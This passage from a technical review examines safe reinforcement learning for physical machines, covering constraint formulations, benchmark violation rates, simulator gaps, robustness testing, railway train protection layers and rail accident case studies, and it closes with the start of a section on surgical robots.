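Lagrangian methods, a common family of algorithms, subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. They raise $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost falls below. This is still a penalty, but the designer no longer has to guess its weight, and a limit in seconds of overspeed is much easier to discuss with a railway engineer than a penalty in points.

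Because the limit applies to an average, it does not prevent long periods of speeding on individual trips. A limit of 0.1 overspeed seconds per trip allows a train to speed for 10 seconds on one trip in a hundred, which would mean five dangerous trips a day on a line with 500 daily trips. The table compares a policy that does this with one that speeds very briefly on every trip.

| Measure | 10 seconds on 1 trip in 100 | 0.1 seconds on every trip |
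|---|---|---|
| Average overspeed per trip | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Chance of more than 1 second | 1% | 0% |
| Average over the worst 1% of trips | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Chance of any overspeed | 1% | 100% |

Each of the other rows corresponds to a stricter kind of limit. A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost of a run exceeds some value: $P(C > c_0) \le \delta$. With $c_0$ at 1 second and $\delta$ at 0.1%, it would reject the first policy. But it ignores how far a run exceeds the value, so 10 seconds and 100 seconds count the same. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the excess into account by limiting the average cost over the worst runs, such as the worst 1%. This average is hard to estimate because such runs are rare. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each policy on 128 episodes (complete runs of the task), and on average only one or two of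 them would belong to the worst 1%.

The strictest version requires every run to be free of violations:

$$P(\text{there is a step } t \text{ with } c(s_t) > 0) = 0$$

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that zero violations is the right target when any violation would be catastrophic, and that limits on the average suit things like battery use or wear. Testing alone cannot show that a policy meets the zero-violation target, and meeting it may be impossible, for instance if a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong.

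*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the total cost with a survival constraint that accounts for violations at each step. Its methods substantially reduced violations on a standard benchmark, but on one task a variant either exceeded the benchmark's average-cost limit or lost most of its reward. The survival constraint and the average-cost limit define safety differently and don't always favour the same policy.

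### How often constrained policies break their limits

Even a limit on average cost is hard to meet. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies with seven safe-RL methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost stayed below 25. The methods were safe on between 25% and 96% of the tasks. A Lagrangian method was safe on the most tasks but earned relatively little reward. Subtracting the cost from the reward met the limit on 88% of tasks at the easiest level but only 25% at the hardest. On the three tasks where some policies learned from camera images, those policies earned less reward and the limit was harder to meet.

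Wagner and colleagues asked how many runs contained no violation at all. They set the cost limit to zero for the existing methods and compared them with their own method, SB-TRPO, on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robots. In one of the harder tasks, a small car has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards:

| Method | Runs without a violation | Average cost | Average reward |
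|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 89% | 8.5 | −2.1 |
| CPO | 82% | 13 | −0.89 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 18 | 2.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 54 | 2.6 |
| CUP | 15% | 110 | 6.1 |

The two safest methods had negative rewards, which means that the car did its job badly. SB-TRPO did the job reasonably well. Its average cost of 18 is below the limit of 25 that Safety Gymnasium studies often use, so an evaluation based on the average alone would have passed the policy. But about a third of its runs contained a violation, and the average cost of those runs was about 53.

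When Wagner and colleagues loosened the limit from 0 to 15, the existing methods became less safe on the easier tasks and gained little reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly but safety clearly worsened. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards in service, even for their own method.

Small evaluations are another problem. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the usual protocol for RL from recorded data, which calls a policy safe if its average cost is within the limit. It evaluates each trained policy on 20 episodes. Even if none of the 20 contained a violation, the true rate could be as high as about one episode in seven, at 95% confidence. Twenty episodes are enough to compare algorithms, but far too few to show that a machine that can injure people is safe.

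All these results come from simulated robots, mostly small ones, so they are little help in estimating how often a train or a surgical robot would break a limit. They do show that a method called "safe" can still produce a policy that commits violations.

### The simulator gap

A policy trained with a perfect reward function can still be dangerous if the simulator is wrong. The risk is greater with RL than with a fixed controller, because training favours whatever behaviour scores best in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of a modelling error. For example, if the simulated brakes respond instantly, a policy rewarded for saving time learns to brake at the last possible moment.

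In Zhou and colleagues' train model, braking starts after a delay and builds up gradually, with time constants that add up to 1.2 seconds. In a simulator that left these out, a train travelling at 20 m/s would stop in roughly 24 metres less than a real one, so the policy would learn to brake too late.

Delay can also make a controller unstable. Suppose a controller corrects 80% of the speed error in each cycle. Without delay, the error shrinks to a fifth of its size each time. If each correction responds to a reading from two cycles earlier, the controller keeps correcting errors it has already corrected. The train then swings above and below the target speed, and an initial error of 1 m/s grows to more than 2 m/s within eight cycles.

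Wear changes the machine gradually. If the brakes weaken from 1 m/s² to 0.9 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s increases from 200 to 222 metres. Sensor faults can be more sudden. If a speed sensor sticks at 15 m/s while the target is 20 m/s, the policy may keep applying power because the measured speed never rises. A simulator without sensor faults would never produce this sequence of observations.

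Some conditions are so rare that they will probably not appear in training. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, training became relatively stable after 1,050 trips. A condition that occurs independently on one trip in 10,000, such as exceptionally slippery rails, has about a 90% chance of never occurring in that many trips. Engineers can add rare conditions to the simulator, but only those they have thought of and know how to model.

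### Domain randomisation

The standard response to the simulator gap is domain randomisation. Engineers vary simulator parameters such as mass, friction or delay during training, so that the policy has to work on a range of simulated machines. They hope the real machine will behave like one of these.

For a train, engineers might draw the braking rate uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s² at the start of each simulated run. The stopping distance from 25 m/s then varies between about 260 and 391 metres. If the policy has no information about the braking rate, the safe choice is always to start braking 391 metres before the stopping point. But RL maximises the average reward over all the runs. A policy that started braking at 347 metres, the stopping distance for a rate of 0.9 m/s², would overrun in a quarter of the runs and could still earn a higher average reward if the penalty for overrunning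 was small. The effect of including weak brakes in training therefore depends on how heavily the reward penalises overruns.

Randomisation prepares the policy only for conditions within the chosen range. A train whose braking deceleration falls to 0.5 m/s², below that range, needs 625 metres to stop, and the policy has not been trained to handle this. A very wide range would cover this case but might make the policy too cautious for anyone to use. Randomisation also varies only what the simulator models. If the simulator omits wheel slip, varying mass or friction will not expose the policy to it. For soft tissue, engineers may not even know which equations to randomise.

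### How much change a controller tolerates

Engineers can measure what a policy tolerates instead of trying to make it tolerate everything. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* for RL controllers on six simulated systems: a cart that balances a pole, a spacecraft landing on a planet, a car on a circular path, a car between two boundaries, a car with adaptive cruise control, and a water tank. They wrote each safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how measurements may change over time. One such rule might require a car to always stay within a set distance of the centre line. Software can use the rule to calculate a safety margin for each run, which is negative if the run breaks the rule.

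The aim was to find the smallest change to the machine that could cause a violation, since small changes are more likely in practice. The search has two layers. The outer layer proposes a change, such as a heavier car or a stronger response to steering. The inner layer then simulates the changed machine many times, searching for the run with the worst safety margin. The outer layer uses these results to propose changes closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples candidates and moves its next samples towards the best ones. Each search was limited to 100 changes, with 100 simulations per change.

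The search found violations on all six machines. The smallest change that caused a violation had a normalised distance of 0.02 for the spacecraft, 0.07 for the car on a circle, 0.11 for cruise control, 0.16 for the car between boundaries, 0.26 for the cart and 0.30 for the water tank. By contrast, a single-layer search with 10,000 simulations found no violations for the spacecraft.

These distances are scaled to allow for different units. For the car between boundaries, for example, reducing one control setting from 20 to about 16.6 and the other from 0.5 to about 0.41 is a change of 0.19. The search found no violation there, although a smaller change in another direction did cause one. A single tolerance such as "plus or minus 10%" can therefore be misleading when several things change together.

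An earlier version, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, also tested conventional controllers. For each controller, they tried 300 random changes to two of the machine's parameters and ran a separate search for small ones:

| Machine | Random changes with a violation: RL | Random changes with a violation: conventional | Smallest violating change: RL | Smallest violating change: conventional |
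|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 66 | 27 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Spacecraft | 99 | 73 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cruise control | 55 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Water tank | 90 | 108 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The conventional controller tolerated much larger changes in cruise control, while the RL controller tolerated larger changes in the water tank. On a seventh machine, which controls the fuel mixture in an engine, neither controller failed within the tested range. These results do not show that RL controllers are generally more fragile, which would be hard to establish with only one controller of each kind per machine.

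The difference in how the controllers failed may matter more. The safety margin of conventional controllers often shrank gradually as the change grew, while that of RL controllers tended to drop abruptly. In the water tank, the RL controller's margin went from positive to negative near a particular inflow rate. A gradual decline gives a maintenance team some warning, but if the margin can drop abruptly, a comfortable margin at today's level of wear is a poor guide to next month's.

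The search can prove that a policy fails, but not that it is safe. Even if it finds no change within a distance of 0.1 that causes a violation, one may still exist. Like domain randomisation, the method also covers only the parameters that engineers choose to vary in the simulator.

### On-off commands and wear

An RL policy may switch repeatedly between extreme commands. When the score rises or falls in proportion to the command, the best command is always at one end of the range, either full power or full braking. Near the point where the best command changes, small sensor errors can make the policy alternate between the two. If the policy makes 10 decisions a second and switches a valve each time, the valve moves 36,000 times an hour. This wears out the valve and makes the real machine differ more from the simulator.

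Designers can discourage switching by penalising frequent commands in the reward, as the air traffic control study does. Zhou and colleagues penalise changes in acceleration, but only above 0.30 m/s³, a threshold chosen for passenger comfort, so a policy could constantly make small corrections without a penalty. A separate rule prevents the train from going directly from traction to braking. On a trip with a planned time of 115 seconds, one of their two policies still changed the train's acceleration several times as it sped up, and used 6% more energy than the human driver. A reward for comfort doesn't necessarily protect the equipment, so reducing wear may require a separate penalty or a fixed limit on how fast commands can change.

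### Differences between training runs

Two training runs with the same code, reward and simulator can produce very different policies. Training starts from random network parameters and makes random choices throughout, all of which depend on a starting number called the seed. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the average score, and with five it extended 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were.

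Safety can vary just as much. Wagner and colleagues used an older Lagrangian method to train five policies for a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit. On average, 60% of runs had no violation, but the standard deviation between policies was 50 percentage points, which is roughly what one would get if three policies were always safe and two never were.

Evidence about a training method therefore can't replace evidence about the particular policy that goes into service. If a manufacturer trains 20 policies and keeps the one that performs best in testing, that policy's test results will tend to overstate its safety. Suppose all 20 violate a limit on 3% of runs, and the manufacturer tests each of them 100 times. The chance that at least one passes without a violation is about 62%, so the manufacturer has to test the chosen policy again on new runs.

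### Exploration on the real machine

Training on the real machine would remove the gap between the simulator and reality. But RL involves trying actions before their consequences are known, and on a railway or in an operating theatre, a single bad action during training could cause an accident.

Training also takes a lot of practice. Wagner and colleagues trained each policy for 20 million steps, which would take 23 days of continuous operation at 10 decisions a second. At the same rate, the 500 million steps in CRAX would take about 19 months. Zhou and colleagues' 1,050 trips of 101 seconds add up to only about 30 hours, which a metro train could in principle complete. But their method explores by adding random noise to each action, and relies on the expert rules to correct unsafe actions before the train moves.

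Some researchers measure violations during training as well as afterwards, though their definitions differ. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measures the share of all training episodes that exceed the cost limit. *CSPO* (2026) groups episodes into epochs and counts the epochs whose average cost is too high, but only after the first 30% of training. Excluding early training is sensible when comparing algorithms in a simulator, but on a real machine that period would probably be the most dangerous, because the policy has learned least.

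A policy that keeps learning in service has the same problem, because it must occasionally try actions other than the one it currently rates best. A safety filter can block the dangerous ones, but Wagner and colleagues note that such filters typically need an accurate model of the machine. Engineers who had such a model would have much less reason to train on the real machine.

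## Train driving and traffic control on high-speed railways

A badly trained policy can injure train passengers only if the rest of the railway's control system fails to stop it. That system has several layers, and RL researchers have mostly worked on the ones that are not mainly responsible for safety.

### Five layers of control

The interlocking controls the points (the movable rails at junctions) and gives each train permission to enter a stretch of track. It blocks any route that conflicts with one already given to another train. ATP uses this permission, called a movement authority, to calculate the train's maximum speed at each location, and brakes the train if it goes faster. ATO drives the train within those limits. A traffic management system monitors all the trains on the line, sets their order and adjusts the timetable after a delay. The driver is the fifth layer.

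*A review of artificial intelligence in train driving and control* (Xie and Yang, 2025) notes that automatic train protection (ATP) typically has to reach safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4) under the railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 has since replaced. Automatic train operation (ATO) works under ATP's protection, so a policy in the ATO layer can drive badly but cannot stop ATP from applying the brakes.

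The driver's role depends on the grade of automation (GoA), an international scale from 0 to 4. At GoA2, software accelerates and brakes the train, but a driver stays in the cab and watches the track. At GoA3 there are staff on board but no driver in the cab, and at GoA4 the train can run with no staff on board. Moving from GoA2 to GoA3 usually removes the only means of spotting obstacles such as fallen trees, because ATP and the interlocking do not detect them.

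### The braking curve

Suppose a train has to stop at a fixed point ahead. If it brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$, it needs $v/b$ seconds. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so the stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A train braking from 350 km/h (97.2 m/s) at 0.6 m/s² takes 162 seconds and about 7.9 km to stop. Halving the deceleration to 0.3 m/s² doubles both figures, to 324 seconds and 15.8 km.

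Rearranged for speed, the formula becomes the safe-speed rule of Zhou and colleagues for a train that has to stop completely:

$$v(d) = \sqrt{2bd}$$

With a braking deceleration $b$ of 0.6 m/s², the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time is 249 km/h at 4 km from the stopping point and 125 km/h at 1 km. The braking curve plots this speed against distance.

The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the European Train Control System (ETCS), Europe's standard ATP system, applies the curve. ETCS starts from the deceleration that the emergency brake can guarantee at each speed and adds the effect of the slope at each location:

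$$A_{safe}(v, d) = A_{brake\_safe}(v) + A_{gradient}(d)$$

A downhill slope of 1% reduces deceleration by about 0.1 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance from 7.9 km to 9.4 km. ETCS also assumes the worst case before the brakes take full effect, in which the train is moving faster than measured and still accelerating. If the true speed could be 2% higher than measured and the brakes take three seconds to build up, a train on level track needs about 8.5 km even if it does not accelerate. Once less than that distance remains, ETCS applies the emergency brake, whatever the driver or the ATO system is doing.

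Before applying the emergency brake, ETCS indicates when the driver should start braking, displays the permitted speed, and sounds a warning if the train exceeds it. On some trains it then applies the ordinary service brake, because frequent emergency braking can damage both train and track.

All of this relies on the train slowing down at least as fast as the curve predicts. ETCS therefore multiplies the brakes' nominal deceleration by correction factors. If the nominal deceleration is 0.75 m/s² and the combined factor is 0.8, the curve uses 0.6 m/s². Engineers can calculate the factor for dry rails from a statistical model of the brakes. They take the factor for wet rails from field tests, because braking on wet rails is still extremely difficult to model.

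The reliability target for the ETCS equipment on the train, one dangerous failure in a billion hours, covers only whether the equipment commands the brakes when it should, not whether the brakes then produce the required deceleration. A train can therefore fail to stop in time even when its SIL 4 equipment works correctly.

### What drives high-speed trains today

China runs the fastest automatically driven trains in service. According to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, trains on the Beijing–Zhangjiakou line have run at 350 km/h under ATO, with a driver in attendance, since the line opened on 30 December 2019. He Chunming, a vice president of the signalling supplier Hollysys, told CGTN that the system can automate about 90% of operations, but people still confirm some key points. He put the braking distance at 350 km/h at about 20 km, which corresponds to a constant deceleration of 0.24 m/s².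 That distance presumably includes a safety margin and assumes gentler braking than in an emergency.

It is not entirely clear whether any part of this ATO system is a learned policy. CGTN reports that intelligent systems build experienced drivers' strategies into their algorithms and generate speed curves automatically, which could equally describe imitation learning, hand-written rules or conventional optimisation. The dates suggest a conventional design. Hollysys says that systems take five to eight years to go from development to deployment, so work on one that entered service in 2019 probably began between 2011 and 2014. One of the main deep RL algorithms for continuous control, which both Zhao and Zhou and colleagues later used for trains, dates from 2015. The supplier could have added learned components since then, but neither CGTN nor Luo (2026), in *AI set to transform high-speed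 rail, adviser says*, mentions any. Luo's interview with a chief researcher at the China Academy of Railway Sciences describes AI that inspects images of passing trains and looks for obstacles near the line, with more advanced functions in the trains themselves expected in future generations.

There is no public evidence that a learned policy drives high-speed trains in China, and some reason to think that none does. Xie and Yang name RL and MPC as methods for the part of an ATO system that generates the driving curve, but their description includes no example of a line in service that uses RL. They conclude that AI in train driving and control is still at an early stage.

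In Europe, standard specifications for main-line ATO at GoA2 have existed since 2023. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, describe a project to go beyond GoA2 on a regional line of about 20 km in Czechia. A converted railcar carries cameras, laser scanners and an automatic driving module, whose commands must always stay within ETCS limits. The test plan covers obstacles at unprotected level crossings and takeover by a remote driver. Gurnik and colleagues report no results and do not describe the driving module as an RL policy. They also treat GoA3 and GoA4 as not yet demonstrated outside metros, whereas Xie and Yang write that main lines around the world already use both.

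### RL train drivers in simulation

Zhao's simulation of Chengdu's metro Line 17 is the most detailed published account of how an RL driver behaves beneath a protective layer. Zhao tested two RL algorithms on the line's eight sections in both directions and recorded no overspeed, because the protective component replaced unsafe commands. However, 30 of the 32 average running times were longer than the timetable allowed, five of them by more than the permitted margin of 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues, by comparison, count a metro train as unpunctual if it is more than three seconds early or late.

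The simulated trains used less energy than the actual operating plan, often less than half as much. But slower trains need less energy, so the comparison does not show how much energy the policies would save if they kept to the timetable.

Zhao also took policies trained on section 8 and ran them on the other sections without further training. These are the running times for one algorithm in one direction:

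| Section | Timetable | Policy trained on this section (average) | Policy trained on section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 s | 106 s | 95 s |
| 2 | 183 s | 228 s | 200 s |
| 3 | 276 s | 289 s | 1,147 s |
| 4 | 104 s | 138 s | 120 s |
| 5 | 104 s | 130 s | 125 s |
| 6 | 105 s | 117 s | 123 s |
| 7 | 105 s | 115 s | 151 s |

On four sections, the policy trained elsewhere kept closer to the timetable than the one trained on that section. On section 3, it took 19 minutes to complete a run that should take less than five. Such a slow train would have brought traffic on the line to a halt, but it would not have hurt anyone, because automatic train protection (ATP) keeps the following trains at a distance.

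A safe trip is weak evidence that the policy is good, so the number of corrections by the protective component is a better measure of the policy than the number of violations. Zhao points out that a broken network that always commands full power could still complete a run, because the protective component would keep slowing the train. To rule this out, he tested such a controller for comparison and counted between 34 and 163 corrections per run. With protection alone, a policy trained by one of the two algorithms needed between 18 and 104 corrections per run on average. Adding a network that learned from the best complete runs after correction reduced this to 0.34 or fewer. For the other algorithm, the average with the additional network was still as high as 27 on one section.

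Computation time was less of a problem, as most decisions took under 0.02 seconds and a typical control cycle is 0.2 seconds. The later journal version, *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025), evaluates the method on the same number of sections and does not report a test on a real train.

A second approach tries to deal with conditions the train cannot measure directly. Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes a policy by Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake that uses a recurrent network to retain information from earlier steps. Such a policy can in principle respond when the train has slowed less than usual after the last few brake commands. Training began with examples of expert driving and continued with RL, and a safety filter could override the policy's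 commands.

Lyu and Miyatake tested the policy in simulation on sections of about 2 km with slopes and changing speed limits. The policy learned faster and performed better than four standard RL algorithms, and its energy use was close to the theoretical minimum. The university's account does not mention a comparison with the ATO systems railways already use, though an operator would probably want that comparison first. The 2 km metro sections are also shorter than the distance a train needs to stop from 350 km/h.

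*Practical Intelligent Automatic Train Operations which Optimize Switching Times Autonomously* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim of practical use. Its method, Meta-ATO, first learns a simulator of the train from a fairly small amount of data, then uses RL to set control parameters that balance comfort, accurate stopping and energy use. The abstract states that the researchers "successfully applied" the method to the "real-world case" of Xi'an Metro Line 9, but it describes a simulator and mentions no test run on the track. The safer reading is that they built the simulator from the line's data and tested the policy inside it, rather than using the policy to drive a train there.

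Another advantage, according to Liu and colleagues, is that Meta-ATO adjusts its own strategy as a train wears, so experts do not have to retune it periodically. This means less work for the operator, but the policy can change after testing, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

### RL for rescheduling

In traffic management, the policy decides the order of trains rather than the force on the wheels. Ten delayed trains that all need the same stretch of track can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and a dispatcher has minutes to choose one.

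*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Integration of Train Trajectory Optimization and Timetable Rescheduling* (2025) plans the order of trains and the speed of each train together. Railways normally plan them separately, so the traffic management system can schedule a run that no train can make, such as ten minutes for a section that takes at least twelve. When the new method reschedules trains, it accounts for each train's minimum running time, limits on overtaking and the number of platforms. The researchers tested it in numerical experiments with adapted data from part of the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line. Computing time grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, which is encouraging because the number of possible train orders grows so quickly.

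None of these studies reports that an RL policy drove a real train or dispatched real traffic, though Meta-ATO is the one unclear case. There appears to be no public record of an accident or injury caused by an RL train controller, but this is poor evidence of safety because there is no confirmed example of such a controller carrying passengers.

### Overspeed, and what happens without ATP

RL researchers discuss overspeed more than any other failure, and it is also the failure that railways are best equipped to stop. Suppose a train travelling at 200 km/h approaches a curve with a limit of 80 km/h. If it decelerates at 0.6 m/s², it has to start braking about 2.2 km before the curve. If the policy fails to brake and the train stays at 200 km/h, it reaches the curve 39 seconds after passing that point. Automatic train protection (ATP) would normally intervene well within that time.

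In July 2013, a train entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela, Spain, at about 179 km/h, more than twice the limit of 80 km/h, and derailed, killing about 80 people. The driver had been on the phone to the train's guard and braked too late. The European Train Control System (ETCS) was not supervising the train there, and the older protection system in use did not enforce the curve's speed limit. A reinforcement learning policy that had learned to brake too late would have produced the same result there. An operator therefore has to check that automatic train protection (ATP) covers every curve on the route and is switched on before letting a policy drive.

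An installed protection system can also give wrong information. In July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou in China. Because of a design flaw, the equipment kept using old data and reported a section of track as clear while a train was on it. A second train ran into the first from behind, and 40 people died. Hollysys described the opposite principle to CGTN, in which the system discards all its data and applies the emergency brake if communication is lost for longer than a set time.

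Neither accident involved machine learning. At Wenzhou, an RL driver would have received the same false permission to proceed as the human driver did. Better training would not have helped, because the error was in the signalling system, which every driver has to trust.

### Low adhesion

The grip between wheel and rail limits how hard a train can brake. On level track the maximum deceleration is roughly $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2007) gives typical values of at least 0.20 for dry rails and as little as 0.10 for wet ones. In severe conditions $\mu$ can drop below 0.03. A deceleration of 0.6 m/s² needs a $\mu$ of about 0.06, so ordinary rain leaves enough grip. At 0.03 the train can decelerate at only about 0.3 m/s².

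Neither a policy nor ATP can increase the grip between wheel and rail. If ATP expects a deceleration of 0.6 m/s² but slippery rails allow only 0.3 m/s², a train travelling at 350 km/h that starts braking 7.9 km before its stopping point will pass that point after 95 seconds, still at about 247 km/h. This is an extreme case, because rails are rarely that slippery for 8 km. A train that started braking 20 km away, as in the Hollysys figure, would still stop in time.

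A collision in Wales shows how this can defeat a working ATP system. On 21 October 2024, a passenger train with a human driver was due to stop in a passing loop near Talerddig, on a line with ETCS, and wait for a train coming the other way. It ran about 1,080 metres past its stopping position and hit the other train while travelling at about 39 km/h. One passenger died. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) found that adhesion before the loop was low, though not exceptionally so for October. The automatic sander, which drops sand on the rails to improve grip, did not work, and the driver did not activate the emergency one. Beyond the loop, the rails were exceptionally slippery and the track ran steeply downhill, so the train did not slow down even though its brakes stayed on.

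The day before, staff had checked the sander with its test button, and it had passed. The button used a different electrical circuit from the one that operated the sander in service, so the check could not have found the probable fault.

The investigators said a possible underlying factor was that the signalling system's safety model assumed trains would brake predictably whatever the state of the rails. The system's designers knew this was not always true, but wrote in their document on braking that allowing for every level of adhesion would make the system too conservative. They left it to drivers to adapt to very slippery rails.

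A policy that replaces the driver takes on this duty too. Zhao's policy cannot perform it because the policy has no input for the state of the rails. A recurrent policy might detect weak braking from the train's recent response, but only after braking has begun, and at 350 km/h a train covers nearly a kilometre in ten seconds. It would probably be better to give the policy forecasts and reports from earlier trains, or to have a fixed rule lower the train's speed when conditions are poor.

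A cautious driver brakes early in autumn, when fallen leaves can make the rails slippery. A reinforcement learning policy rewarded for saving time will tend to brake as late as automatic train protection (ATP) permits. It therefore relies on the train achieving the predicted deceleration at every stop, even when the rails are too slippery to allow it.

### Station overruns and repeated emergency braking

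In a station overrun, the train stops beyond its intended position at the platform. A train that brakes from 80 km/h at 0.6 m/s² needs 412 metres to stop. If the braking is 5% weaker than this and the policy does not correct for it, the train stops about 22 metres too far along, nearly the length of a coach. Passengers may then be unable to get out, or may step out where there is no platform if the doors open anyway. ATP does not prevent this if the movement authority continues beyond the platform, because the train has not broken any limit. If the authority ends just beyond the platform, the same error can trigger an emergency stop. Hollysys's chief engineer told CGTN that precise stopping is one of the core challenges of high-speed automation.

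A policy that drives too close to the limits can cause ATP to apply the emergency brakes repeatedly. Each intervention is safe in the sense that ATP has worked as intended, but hard braking can throw standing passengers off their feet, and frequent emergency braking damages wheels and track.

Human drivers have a milder version of the same problem. ETCS displays encourage them to stay close to the permitted speed, and the Talerddig investigators found that one train had recorded 17 automatic service-brake interventions in 21 days. The operator did not know how often this happened because it lacked the software to read the recorder that stored the interventions. An operator with an RL driver would need that data from the first day, for the same reason that Zhao counted corrections. If interventions become more frequent, the policy or the train has changed, even if no limit has yet been broken.

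### Deadlock

A rescheduling policy cannot easily cause a collision, because the interlocking blocks conflicting routes, but it can still bring traffic to a standstill. On a single-track line with a two-track passing loop, for example, the policy might send two eastbound trains into the loop while a westbound train waits on the single track just beyond it. The westbound train cannot enter because both loop tracks are full, and the eastbound trains cannot leave because the westbound train is in their way, so a train has to reverse.

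The mistake was admitting the second eastbound train, and it became irreversible before any train had stopped. This exact situation is unlikely on most high-speed lines because each track normally carries traffic in one direction. Something similar can happen at a station if delayed trains fill every platform and the track they need to leave by is occupied. This usually causes long delays, but passengers stuck for hours in a train without power or air conditioning can fall ill, and some may try to climb out onto the track. A dispatcher has time to intervene if the policy's plan is clear enough for them to see the problem coming.

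### Virtual coupling

Conventional high-speed signalling in effect treats the train ahead as a fixed obstacle, so the following train must always be able to stop before reaching it. Virtual coupling would relax this rule. The trains exchange data by radio and run as a convoy, and the second train counts on the first also needing some distance to stop. If $b_1$ is the deceleration of the first train, $b_2$ that of the second, and $\tau$ the delay before the second train brakes, the smallest gap that lets both stop safely from the same speed is, as long as the second train does not brake harder than the first,

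$$d_{gap} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_2} - \frac{1}{b_1}\right)$$

At 350 km/h, with a two-second delay and both trains braking at 0.6 m/s², the gap is only 194 metres, compared with more than 7.9 km under the normal rule. Xie and Yang list greater line capacity among the idea's main attractions.

The saving depends almost entirely on both trains braking at the same rate. If the second train brakes at 0.5 m/s² instead of 0.6, the gap needed grows to about 1.8 km. If slippery rails reduce its braking to 0.3 m/s², the gap needed is 8.1 km. The same gap is needed if the second train brakes normally but the first hits an obstacle and stops almost at once.

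Suppose the trains are 1 km apart and start braking at the same moment, the first at 0.6 m/s² and the second at 0.5 m/s². They collide after 141 seconds at a relative speed of about 51 km/h, but for most of that time nothing looks wrong because both trains are slowing down.

An RL policy would be a natural candidate for controlling the gap, and a reward for capacity would push it to make the gap as small as it could. Current ATP would not allow such short distances, so virtual coupling differs from the other failure modes in that engineers would have to change the protective layer itself. The technology is still some way off. Xie and Yang cite a review of 200 papers that lists complete models of train motion and real-time controllers among the subjects for future research.

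### Which failures matter most

The ranking below assumes that an RL policy drives or dispatches a train protected by a working ATP system. It places severe failures that other layers may not stop above those that they normally stop. The ranking is a judgement because there are no accident statistics for RL train controllers. The times come from the examples above.

| Rank | Failure | Possible consequence | Time to harm | What catches it |
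|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low adhesion | Collision or derailment | About 95 seconds after braking starts | Nothing reliably; sand, lower speeds and brakes that do not depend on wheel grip all help |
| 2 | Too little space under virtual coupling | Collision | About 140 seconds after braking starts | A new form of ATP that supervises the gap between trains |
| 3 | Overspeed | Derailment | About 40 seconds after the missed braking point | ATP, where it is installed and active |
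| 4 | Station overrun | Falls from doors, or entry into an occupied section | About 40 seconds after braking starts | Door controls and staff; ATP only at the end of the movement authority |
| 5 | Repeated emergency braking | Falls, damaged wheels and track | Immediate for falls, weeks or more for damage | No layer prevents it, but recorded interventions reveal it |
| 6 | Rescheduling deadlock | Stranded passengers | Hours | Dispatchers; the interlocking prevents a collision |

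Low adhesion ranks first because it exists today and the policy and automatic train protection (ATP) can both be wrong about it for the same reason. Virtual coupling endangers nobody at present, but ranks second because of the harm it could cause if a railway introduced it. Overspeed would rank first on any line where ATP was missing or switched off.

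## Surgical robots

Surgical robots have no equivalent of automatic train protection (ATP), which can detect danger from a train's speed and position. A similar safety system for surgery would have to recognise which tissue the instrument is touching and what lies behind it. Most of that information comes from the camera image, which the policy also relies on, so one misleading image can cause both the policy and the safety system to fail.

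### From endoscope image to instrument motion

In keyhole surgery, instruments enter the abdomen through narrow tubes called trocars, and a camera called an endoscope shows the surgeon the tissue and the instrument tips. On most surgical robots, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and the robot's arms repeat the movements inside the patient. A learned policy controls the arms in place of the surgeon, and sometimes also selects the next step.

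*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy, trained by imitation learning, that removes a rabbit's appendix. In each cycle, the policy receives the endoscope image and the roll, downward tilt and depth of each of its two instruments. A neural network computes the next 16 actions from the two latest observations. Each action specifies how the tips move, how far the jaws open, and whether to switch on electrosurgery, an electric current that cuts or seals tissue. The robot carries out three of the actions and then starts a new cycle. At five actions a second, each cycle determines about 0.6 seconds of movement.

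Small delays matter at the scale of surgery. The robot arm takes 85 milliseconds to begin responding to a command. At the controller's top speed of 50 millimetres per second, an instrument tip travels about 4 millimetres in that time, which is more than the width of many small arteries.

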